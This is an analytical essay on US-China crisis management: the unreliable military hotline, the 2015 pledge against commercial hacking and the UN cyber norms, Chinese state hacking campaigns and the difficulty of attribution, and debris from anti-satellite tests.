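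The new link did little to change this. In March 2009, eleven months after Gates's test call, Chinese vessels surrounded the surveillance ship *Impeccable*. "No one answered. It just rang," Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). It took about 24 hours for officials of the two militaries to speak. David Sedney, who had negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. On sensitive subjects, he said, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened.

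*Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020) reports that the two sides had used the link only four times by 2014. It cites an Australian analyst, John Garnaut, who found that China had twice cut off the link for long periods in protest at American actions. But it also mentions a call that the PLA requested with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea, so Beijing evidently found the link useful for making complaints. Neither side seems to have used it when the Chinese navy seized the American underwater glider in 2016.

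The one clear success came in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election. General Mark Milley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial meetings between retired officers and scholars of the two countries. The Pentagon had learned of China's fears through these meetings, so Milley knew what he needed to say before he called.

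In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings. News reports often say it also suspended the hotline, but the published list of cancellations did not include it. The omission made little difference, since neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach his counterpart during the visit.

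China's refusal in February 2023 was more explicit. An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and within hours Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". That same weekend Washington called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing because of the balloon, so it too withheld a conversation to show displeasure, though not on a crisis line.

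In November 2023, Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts, but contacts resumed slowly. In May 2024, the two defence ministers held their first face-to-face talks in 18 months, Semafor (2024) reported. The first call between regional commanders took place that September. The main dialogues were running again by the end of the year, according to the Indian news site Firstpost.

### Two ideas of what a hotline is for

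When American officials think of a hotline, they mostly have in mind the one between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis and later used dozens of times. They think a hotline matters most when relations are worst. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2021) urged the United States and China not to freeze crisis communications "at the precise moment when these channels are most necessary".

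Many Chinese strategists distrust hotlines because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to keep operating near China's coast, which is also why China gains little from polite intercepts. Freeman and McFarland sum up this objection as "seatbelts for speeders". Zhou Bo, the retired PLA officer who attended the SHADE meetings, told the South China Morning Post that if Americans want no accidents, they should stay away or fly less. The PLA's 2020 textbook on strategy, as quoted in the Pacific Forum paper, says that smart crisis management means avoiding unfavourable crises rather than intervening once they have begun. The PLA thinks American activity near China causes the crises, so it expects the Americans to avoid them.

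Some Chinese scholars also see silence as a useful tool. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China deliberately refuses calls and delays communication to show resolve and apply pressure. Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, shares the worry that hotlines serve American freedom of action, but he has still proposed one between regional commanders.

Americans make the seatbelt argument too. Stokes and Cooper trace it to the American strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that states often deter each other with a danger that neither fully controls. Reducing that danger may lead one side to take more risks. Stokes and Cooper worry that China, rather than the United States, would do so, because a Beijing confident that American forces would not escalate might push harder against weaker neighbours. They suggest that Washington should perhaps insist that China accept crisis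 arrangements with those neighbours before the United States agrees to more of its own with China.

The record gives little support to the seatbelt argument that a hotline emboldens American commanders to take risks. A hotline could do so only if they expected China to answer, and they have had no reason to expect that since 1999. American aircraft also kept flying near China through 2022 and 2023, even though Beijing had cut most contacts, and Chinese pilots kept intercepting them. A dependable link might still encourage risk-taking, but the two countries have never had one.

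The idea that Beijing uses the channels as a signal fits the history of breaks and resumptions much better. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, notes that hotlines are often among the first things to suffer when Beijing is upset about Taiwan. A particular silence is harder to interpret. The Jamestown Foundation paper argues that when Chinese leaders do not answer, they see no immediate threat of escalation, and that when they do, they are worried. The calls of 2020 and 2023 fit that reading. But a slow bureaucracy also produces silence, because Chinese officials generally cannot talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An American officer whose call goes unanswered cannot tell whether Chinese leaders are calm or undecided, and it would be reckless to assume they are calm.

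None of these crises led to fighting even though the calls failed, which weakens the American view. But the crises were slow, because China was already holding an aircrew or a drone, or the balloon was already in the sea, and a day's delay did little harm. After a sinking near Taiwan, the two sides might not be able to wait a day. The 2020 call is the best evidence that a conversation can prevent something worse, although nobody can know what China would have done without it.

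China and India, by comparison, now have at least six military hotlines along the 2,100-mile line between their forces, where the two armies have clashed several times. Battalion and brigade commanders can talk immediately, without 48 hours' notice. China also has a hotline with the Philippines, but did not respond on it during a South China Sea dispute in August 2023. Beijing does not object to hotlines in general, but it answers them when it wants to keep a dispute small. It has reason to want that on the Indian border, where neither army can expect the other to leave.

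### The working group and the unsigned memorandum

The two militaries also discuss how to talk in a crisis. Their Crisis Communications Working Group first met in October 2020, and the defence ministers agreed in May 2024 to convene such a group again. In November 2025, after meeting Dong, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a longstanding ritual. By July 2026 the Pentagon's senior official for China was describing military communication as "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026) in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes.

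The group, now called the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's international cooperation office led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was the group's fourth meeting, as the Chinese defence ministry stated in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Some reports, including the one from UA.News, called it the first, probably because it was the first since the September summit. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but if the Chinese count begins in 2020, the group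 has met four times in six years.

A Chinese analyst who spoke anonymously to the South China Morning Post thought the group too junior. UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？*, a Taiwanese summary of that newspaper's report, quotes the analyst as saying existing channels can handle close encounters between ships and aircraft, but not a crisis involving nuclear weapons, or rising tension over Taiwan, the South China Sea or Korea. Another of the newspaper's sources said the two countries still had no institutionalized system for managing crises at the top, according to the Russian news agency Interfax in *КНР и США разрабатывают соглашение для предотвращения инцидентов между военными*.

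An MOU might help to fill that gap. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries agreed, after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, to sign one on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Beijing disclosed the agreement first. By mid-November the talks were going slowly. Three sources told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department seemed to disagree about what the document should cover. One of them said that Beijing appeared ready to finish it, but the Americans were divided over how far to cooperate with China.

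This reverses the usual roles, since for decades Washington pressed for such arrangements and Beijing hesitated. But it is weak evidence that Beijing has changed its mind about hotlines. Freeman and McFarland found that China has routinely negotiated new channels after a crisis to repair relations, then rarely used them in the next one. The contents of the MOU will therefore matter more than the signature. As of 17 November, neither government had published the procedures or said who could activate the channels or what each side would have to do, according to the Mexican outlet Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*.

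The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there were no reports that they signed the MOU. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and at a three-way summit with Russia the same day Xi called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", Global Times reported. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described the MOU as unfinished. It remains unsigned as of early December 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again within days, which would be an obvious occasion to sign it. Hegseth and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the Pacific commander, may also travel to China soon. Paparo would be the first Pacific commander to visit since 2015.

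### What gets a link used

USIP's *How the Japan-China Hotline Can Help Stop Crisis from Turning into Conflict* points out that two governments can make a hotline just by exchanging mobile phone numbers. It says the equipment matters less than an understanding that each side will answer when the other calls. The Defense Telephone Link lacks that understanding.

A hotline needs people whose job is to answer it. The 2015 annex asks the caller to name a particular official, who may be travelling, asleep or, given the recent purges in the PLA, no longer in the post. The two sides could avoid this by exchanging the names and numbers of duty officers. Their low rank would also help, since answering a call is less of a political statement for a major than for a minister. Washington has high turnover too. Freeman and McFarland suggest a nonpartisan China coordinator, attached to the National Security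 Council, who would stay on when administrations change.

The officers should also be in the habit of using the line. Sedney's experience shows that test calls and greetings do not build this habit, because they prove only that the telephone works. Small factual messages would be better practice, such as a notice that an aircraft is overdue or that a drone has stopped responding. The two countries already had a direct link for warnings about collisions in space. The 2015 annex provides for a yearly review of all proposed calls, which could show whether such calls were becoming more common.

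Authority to answer is the hardest condition to meet, because Chinese officers who talk to a foreign government before their leaders approve a response risk accusations of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland therefore favour a text link, as proposed by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. A duty officer could acknowledge a message without replying, then pass it up the chain for leaders to read in their own time. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also carried text, which spared leaders from relying on live interpreters. A text link would not make Chinese leaders decide faster, but the sender would at least know that the message had arrived, which the Americans did not know in 2009.

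Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum warn in their Pacific Forum paper that the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department, the US embassy in Beijing and US Indo-Pacific Command could all try to manage the same crisis. They recommend that these agencies decide in advance who will talk to Beijing, and rehearse it.

Finally, the two sides would have to agree on when to call. The annex relaxes its rules during a "crisis" but does not define one. The Pentagon thought the balloon was the kind of event the link was for, while Beijing saw an American provocation that did not deserve a conversation. A list of events, perhaps including a collision, shots fired, or a missing ship or aircraft, would avoid the argument over the word. If each side promised to acknowledge a message about any of these within, say, an hour, refusing to answer would be a clear breach.

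Beijing would probably resist a long list of triggers, since it would lose the option of refusing a call. It might accept a short list limited to cases where silence gains it nothing, such as a search for survivors. It would be least likely to accept triggers related to Taiwan, where it may want Washington to worry.

Freeman and McFarland would also invest in contacts that Beijing has less reason to cut off, because it could suspend even a well-designed link. Their model is the talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s, when the two governments did not recognize each other and President Eisenhower was threatening China with nuclear weapons. The meetings were reportedly little more than structured shouting matches, but both governments kept them going until Henry Kissinger visited China in 1971. Unofficial meetings of the kind that helped in 2020 are another example. Washington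 has recently weakened some of the publicly funded institutions behind them, including the US Institute of Peace, where Freeman and McFarland both used to work.

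## The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking and the UN cyber norms

In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack companies to steal secrets for their business rivals. Unlike the encounter rules at sea, this promise had a penalty attached, because Washington had prepared sanctions and was openly threatening to use them. As a small part of the bargain, the two governments opened a hotline for hacking cases in 2016 between the US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It is separate from the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries.

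### From talks to threats

For years American officials complained privately to China about the hacking of US companies, and Chinese officials denied it. According to Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?*, the Americans changed their approach in the spring of 2013, when the national security adviser and the defence secretary named China in public. The security company Mandiant had made this easier in February by publishing a report that traced a hacking group it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the PLA. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a group that breaks into a network and stays there to steal data.

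That year the two governments set up a Cyber Working Group, which Washington viewed as a diplomatic coup, according to the Associated Press's *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (2014). But at the time, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), was leaking documents that showed how widely the United States itself spied, so Chinese officials could answer American complaints with their own.

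DW's *China summons US ambassador over cyberspying charges* (2014) reported that on 19 May 2014 American prosecutors announced charges against five PLA officers for stealing secrets from companies in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries, allegedly to help Chinese state-owned firms. The companies included Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that the Chinese government and military had "never engaged or participated in cyber theft of trade secrets", and it suspended the working group. By June an American official was asking for the group to resume, but it never did.

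Military contacts had often broken down in the same way. But this time, the number of Chinese intrusions that American researchers could see started to fall that summer, just as the talks stopped, so the talks cannot have caused the fall.

On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let the government freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of anyone who profited from their thefts. Covering those who profited was important because the five officers were unlikely ever to stand trial in the United States, while a state-owned company that trades abroad has a lot to lose. By the end of August newspapers were reporting that sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals were nearly ready. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit in late September. The week before the visit, Obama told business leaders that the measures would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship" if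 China did not resolve the problem.

Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to meet officials from the Treasury, the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies between 9 and 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). After an all-night session, the administration held off on the sanctions but kept them available, as Hackett (2015) reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*. Brookings had expected Obama to go ahead with sanctions unless China's conduct changed significantly and permanently, but he accepted a promise instead.

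### What the pledge covered

The two presidents announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage.

Nearly every phrase narrows the pledge. "Cyber-enabled" excludes theft by an engineer who takes a drawing out of the building, and "knowingly support" excludes hacking that the government can say it knew nothing about. The last clause makes a breach depend on purpose, so a state that steals a jet engine design breaks the pledge if it aims to help its airliner manufacturer, but not if it aims to build a better fighter.

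The agreement did not restrict spying for reasons of state, as Bing noted in *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. It therefore left alone operations like the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, a breach that Washington had disclosed earlier in 2015 and that officials traced to China. Washington wanted this exclusion. Segal and Laskai explain in *A New Old Threat*, a paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, that the administration regarded hacking for national security as something all states do, and objected only to hacking private companies for commercial gain.

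Obama announced the deal beside Xi and said that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain", according to remarks published by the USC US-China Institute. China had said much the same about itself in 2014, so on paper each side gave up something it denied doing. This made the agreement easy to sign, since Beijing did not have to admit wrongdoing and Washington lost nothing it wanted to keep. Xi also got a state visit without the threat of sanctions.

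China made a similar promise to Britain the following month, and later to Australia and Canada. In November 2015 the G20 group of large economies, which includes China, accepted the same norm.

### The dialogue and the hotline

The agreement also created a ministerial dialogue to replace the defunct working group. The US attorney general and the homeland security secretary led one side, and Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, led the other. The dialogue's main job was to review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases.

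If American investigators traced a break-in to a server in Shanghai, they would send a request to the Chinese police, following guidelines that the ministers approved at their first meeting. The guidelines set out what information a request should contain and how soon the other side should reply, according to the US Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). If the reply was late or useless, an American official could raise the case on the hotline, and the ministers could review it at their next meeting.

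The hotline was mainly a way to follow up on slow requests. The two sides promised it in September 2015 and settled its scope and procedures in June 2016, when they also agreed to test it before September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). In August 2016, China's public security ministry said the hotline was running. The two governments later described it as also being for urgent problems in significant cybersecurity incidents. They did not publish how often they used it.

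The arrangement suited crimes that neither state wanted, such as email fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. By the third meeting, the two countries were keeping a joint status report on their cases and planning regular exchanges of malware samples and malicious internet addresses, according to the US Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

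It was much less suited to handling state hacking. The Chinese delegation included the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service that Washington would later accuse of directing commercial theft. A request about one of its operations would have asked the Chinese police to investigate another ministry. At the time of the first dialogue, Chinese state media reported that an investigation had found the personnel-office breach to be an ordinary crime with no state involvement.

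In 2017 the Trump administration folded the talks, originally planned for twice a year, into a broader Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue that also covered deportations, drugs and fugitives. According to the US Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, the two sides reaffirmed the 2015 pledge at the dialogue's meeting that October and hoped to meet again in 2018. No meeting took place that year.

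### Counting intrusions

The best-known evidence on whether China kept its word comes from FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. Its 2016 report, *Redline Drawn*, covers the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. The report counts 262 compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network, with 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. It also charts the number of compromises active each month, which was about 60 in February 2013, according to Segal and Laskai. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives more than 70 for April 2014, 40 for July 2015 and fewer than five for May 2016.

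The chart's monthly totals must include break-ins that were still under way, not just new attacks, as news reports assumed. Spread over the chart's forty months, 262 compromises come to only six or seven new ones a month. An intruder who stayed for half a year would appear in six monthly totals.

The number of active compromises on the chart could therefore fall because victims were removing intruders sooner, even if the attacks continued. In Mandiant's investigations, which cover hackers of every nationality, the typical intruder went unnoticed for 229 days in 2013 and 146 days in 2015. At a steady rate of attack, that alone would cut the number of active compromises by about a third. The figures for the final months are also too low, because many break-ins from early 2016 would not have been discovered by the time FireEye published in June. Neither effect is big enough to explain a fall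 of more than 90 percent.

FireEye's data was also incomplete. It came from the company's own customers and from victims who hired its investigators, and it covered groups the company already knew. A new group, or an old one with new tools and better habits, would be missing until somebody connected the evidence. If China had moved its commercial spying to more careful people, the chart would have looked much the same.

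Still, the decline was probably real. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so it had little to gain by announcing that there were fewer of them. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, John Carlin, the Justice Department's head of national security, agreed that attacks had become fewer and more focused. The most persuasive evidence comes from Rob Joyce of the NSA, who told reporters in November 2018 that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the deal. Joyce had access to far better information than FireEye, and he had no reason to flatter Beijing while accusing it of breaking the agreement.

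The hacking continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three of them broke into four firms connected with making semiconductors, though FireEye did not see them take anything. Another group was inside an American high-tech company's network from August 2015 to March 2016, a period that included the summit, and collected files on navigation software. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, did not think that China was "packing up and going home", according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

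### Why the number fell

FireEye gave the pledge little credit because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. It instead credited Xi's reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure in general. This seems a little too dismissive of the pledge. By Dark Reading's figures, the count fell by about 30 in the fifteen months before July 2015 and by another 35 or more in the ten months after it. The decline sped up around the time of the sanctions threat and the summit, even allowing for the undercount at the end.

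Two of the explanations for the decline are domestic. Xi was reorganizing the PLA, and on the last day of 2015 he put its cyber units under a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. Units probably hack less while they are changing commanders and offices, but this can't explain a decline that started eighteen months earlier. Xi was also running an anti-corruption campaign against officials who used state resources for personal gain, and a military hacker who sold stolen designs on the side would have been an obvious target. The campaign began in late 2012, early enough to have contributed to the decline, but nobody outside China knows how much of the hacking was done for private profit.

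If these were the only causes, Chinese hacking should have fallen everywhere, but reports suggest it rose in some places. Segal cites a finding by the Russian firm Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Segal and Laskai say that attacks in Southeast Asia also increased. FireEye observed one group that had apparently stopped targeting American organizations but was using hacked servers in the United States to break into organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Hackers would behave this way if someone had told them that attacking American targets now had more serious consequences.

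The most cynical explanation is that China only changed who did the hacking. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing was already planning to move commercial espionage from the PLA's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones under the Ministry of State Security, and that it presented the resulting lull to Obama as a concession. A later American indictment lends this some support, alleging that a group linked to the ministry was active from about 2006 to 2018, a period that includes the lull. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with Joyce's assessment, unless the NSA was also missing the new operators.

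The indictment of the five officers and the threat of sanctions best fit the timing and the choice of victims. It probably helped a great deal that Xi was already tightening control over the PLA's hackers, so Washington's threats pushed him toward something he was half inclined to do anyway. In *Chinese-American Relations in Cyberspace* (2019), published in a journal of the PLA's own academy, Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment and the Chinese scholar Lyu Jinghua wrote that the two sides had at first largely carried out the agreement.

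### How the pledge failed

In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, which makes satellite-navigation equipment. Joyce made his public accusation a year later, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had no factual basis.

The main charges followed on 20 December 2018, against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The US Department of Justice said that they belonged to the hacking group APT10, worked for a Tianjin company called Huaying Haitai, and acted with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly attacked managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computer systems and store their data. Breaking into one provider can give hackers access to all its clients. The providers' clients were in at least a dozen countries and in industries from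 banking to mining. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the same day that the hacking broke China's 2015 commitment to Britain and its G20 commitment, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

Rosenstein, in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, said that the alleged hacking violated the 2015 pledge. As evidence of a commercial motive, he said that many victims worked in sectors that Beijing had chosen for growth in its industrial plan, Made in China 2025. That inference is reasonable, but some of those sectors also matter to the armed forces. No court has tested it, because the two accused men have never stood trial.

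In 2018 Washington brought charges but did not sanction the companies that gained from the thefts, although Segal and Laskai were urging it to. By then it had also put tariffs on Chinese exports, tightened the rules on Chinese investment and shut Chinese telecoms companies out of American contracts. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have concluded that it had little left to gain by keeping the agreement. I think this is the most useful part of their argument, because a threat restrains someone only if they expect to escape the punishment by complying. In 2015 Xi could get a successful summit by restraining the hackers, but by 2018 restraint would have spared China very little.

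### The eleven UN norms

The 2015 fact sheet also welcomed a report finished that July by a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The report contained eleven voluntary norms, which American officials call peacetime norms because the law of armed conflict applies in wartime.

| Norm | How another state could detect a breach |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable | It hardly could; the norm is too general |
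| After an incident, weigh all the evidence, including how hard attribution is | By examining the evidence behind an accusation |
| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for wrongful cyber acts | By tracing traffic there, though proving knowledge is hard |
| Exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists | By asking, and seeing whether help comes |
| Respect human rights online, including privacy | Through courts, journalists and users |
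| Do not damage critical infrastructure, contrary to international law | The damage is usually visible, its author often is not |
| Protect your own critical infrastructure | Only partly, from outside |
| Answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack | By asking, and seeing whether help comes |
| Keep supply chains secure and curb the spread of malicious tools | By inspecting products |
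| Report software vulnerabilities responsibly | Rarely, since a state that hoards a flaw keeps it secret |
| Do not attack other states' emergency response teams, or use your own to attack | As with infrastructure |

The most important norm for the United States and China is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs the services it provides to the public. Each state decides for itself what counts as critical. A 2021 UN report gave examples including power, water, health care, transport, telecommunications and elections. The norm applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that thinks its attack was lawful can also say it respected the norm.

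The UN General Assembly called on all members in December 2015 to be guided by the report. A new group of experts failed in 2017 because its members could not agree on how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyberattacks. In 2018 the Assembly created two rival bodies, an expert group that the United States wanted and an open-ended working group, open to every member state, that Russia wanted. Both still endorsed the eleven norms in 2021.

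A second open-ended working group then met until July 2025. Its most practical product was a directory of contact points, which opened in 2024 and lets an official handling an incident find the right person in another government. Members adopted the group's final report by consensus. It replaced the group with a permanent Global Mechanism that was due to start work in 2026, with regular plenary meetings, smaller groups on particular subjects and a review every five years. The new body also decides by consensus, so China, Russia or the United States can block any new norm.

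### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is an American name for Chinese hackers who break into the systems that run civilian services. In 2024 FBI Director Christopher Wray told a House committee that they were preparing to cause real harm to American citizens. The hackers had been in communications, energy, transport and water networks, in some cases for at least five years, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice that draws on Reuters. They mostly used tools already on the victims' systems, which makes an intruder look like an ordinary administrator.

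Officials fear that in a conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, the hackers could cut power or close ports to cause panic and slow an American military response. But McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, adds that the same networks are good places to gather intelligence. Spying on a network requires the same foothold as sabotaging it.

In a court-authorized operation in December 2023, the United States removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of hacked routers. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by October 2026 researchers had found that the hackers had built another network and used it in a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure targets. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, calls it Silent Train. Each time,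 the hackers took a new route to the target through as many as six virtual networks and hacked devices. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) reports that in August 2026 federal authorities disrupted another yearslong campaign from China, which used hacked internet-connected devices.

Salt Typhoon, a different operation, looks like traditional espionage. It became public in 2024, when American officials said that hackers had entered at least nine US telecoms companies, taken call records and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links the group to the Ministry of State Security. According to Constantin's *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (2026), a bipartisan House report says that three Chinese state carriers kept equipment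 and network links in the United States after Washington had pushed them out of the market, and ties them to the hack.

Beijing denies both. It called the Volt Typhoon charges extremely irresponsible and politically motivated, and in 2025 it in turn accused the NSA of hacking the Asian Winter Games in Harbin and the centre that keeps China's official time. The denials may be less firm in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva the previous December had linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan, in remarks that the American side took as an indirect admission and a warning.

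Neither operation clearly breaks any of the promises described so far. Salt Typhoon was spying on a government and its officials, which the 2015 pledge deliberately did not cover. The UN norm forbids damage, so on a literal reading Volt Typhoon's hackers can stay in a power company's network for years without violating it, and no one has shown that they have switched anything off. Washington could propose a norm against breaking into civilian infrastructure at all, but it would then have to accept that norm for its own hackers. Since 2018, US Cyber Command's strategy has been to disrupt attackers at the source, inside foreign networks.

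The US has also eased some of its pressure over hacking to protect trade. The Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company over the Salt Typhoon hacks in January 2025. That December the Financial Times reported that the administration had dropped a plan to sanction the Ministry of State Security because it might endanger the trade truce with China. In September 2026 Washington was reportedly preparing to raise hacking again, this time attacks directed by AI (Stan 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*).

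### A treaty or voluntary norms

Russia and China want the UN to work towards a legally binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace. They argue that voluntary norms leave states free to do as they like, and that existing law, written for armies and territory, has gaps. Russia submitted an outline of a convention in 2023. The United States and most of its allies answer that the UN Charter and other international law already apply, and that states should first follow the norms they have. They also suspect that a treaty would help governments control what people say online. A code of conduct that China and Russia proposed in 2011 and revised in 2015 covered information that might disturb a country's political and social stability, as well as attacks on its computers. The 2025 report left the question of a treaty open for the new mechanism.

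The UN adopted a binding convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it is meant to help police forces exchange evidence and prosecute criminals, and it puts no limits on a government's own hackers.

The American side has the stronger argument, mainly because the treaty's supporters have not explained how anyone would check compliance. The 2015 pledge was not legally binding, yet it coincided with the largest known drop in Chinese hacking of American companies. The eleven norms are not binding either, and there is no comparable sign that they have restrained anyone. Unlike the norms, the pledge was backed by sanctions. The treaty's supporters do have a good point that a legally binding agreement can make a routine harder to drop. The American and Soviet navies kept holding their annual reviews through the worst years of the 1980s, while the cyber dialogue lapsed after the 2017 meeting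 without either side formally ending it.

### Attribution

Both sanctions and treaties depend on knowing who carried out a hack. FireEye said it never finds a "smoking gun". Its analysts collect clues over time, such as the tools a group uses, the language settings in its malware, the hours it keeps, the servers it rents and the victims it picks. A careful hacker can fake some of these, but people make mistakes, and the clues together tend to show who was responsible.

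That may be enough to tie a break-in to a group. To show that China had broken the 2015 pledge, Washington also had to tie the group to the government and show that the government meant to help a company. FireEye admitted that it often could not show this intent, because navigation software is as useful to an army as to a manufacturer, and outsiders rarely see where stolen data goes. Levite and Lyu conclude that verifying promises about cyberspace is "anywhere between difficult to impossible".

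American investigators have become good at the earlier steps. In the APT10 case they named two men, their employer, its city and the intelligence bureau behind them, but the charges came more than three years after the 2015 pledge. A ship's captain sees a breach at sea as it happens, while a company may not learn that its designs were stolen until a competitor has used them. By then, a government that wants to punish the thief has to reopen an old dispute, whatever the current state of relations.

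Publishing proof of hacking can also help the hackers avoid detection. After a report in late 2014 exposed a favourite tool of one Chinese group, FireEye watched the group develop replacements that were harder to detect. Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs hopes that publishing Volt Typhoon's methods will make it harder for the hackers to hide. It may for a while, but it also shows them which traces his team had learned to recognise.

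## Space debris, collision warnings and anti-satellite tests

Satellites are much easier to track than hackers. The US military, other governments and some companies follow them with radars and telescopes, so when a satellite breaks up, observers in several countries notice and can usually tell whose it was. Chinese and US interests also overlap more in orbit than in computer networks, because debris can hit either country's satellites, whoever created it.

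### Why debris is a shared danger

Space debris consists of dead satellites, spent rocket stages and the pieces they shed. In low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometres, objects travel at about seven kilometres a second or faster, and two objects on crossing paths can collide at ten kilometres a second. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Each collision makes more fragments, which can cause more collisions. In the worst case, which engineers call Kessler syndrome after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, this process would sustain itself and make some orbits too dangerous to use.

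On 11 January 2007 China used a missile to destroy Fengyun-1C, one of its ageing weather satellites, 865 kilometres above the Earth. The test created 3,536 pieces larger than 10 centimetres, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided by accident with a dead Russian one. *An Analysis of the FY-1C, Iridium 33, and Cosmos 2251 Fragments* (Liou, 2013) called these the two worst satellite breakups in history and estimated that they had also produced hundreds of thousands of fragments too small to track.

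China's test left long-lasting debris because it took place at 865 kilometres, where the air is too thin to exert much drag. At 400 kilometres, where the International Space Station flies, drag brings debris down within a few years. CelesTrak's 2008 analysis, *Chinese ASAT Test*, forecast that about 6 percent of the pieces would fall within ten years and that 79 percent would still be in orbit after a century. This may be too pessimistic, because by Liou's count about a tenth of the fragments from the test and the 2009 collision had come down by January 2013. The collision happened somewhat lower, which would explain part of the difference.

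The United States shot down one of its own satellites in February 2008 at an altitude of only about 250 kilometres, and the last tracked piece of debris had fallen by the end of 2009.

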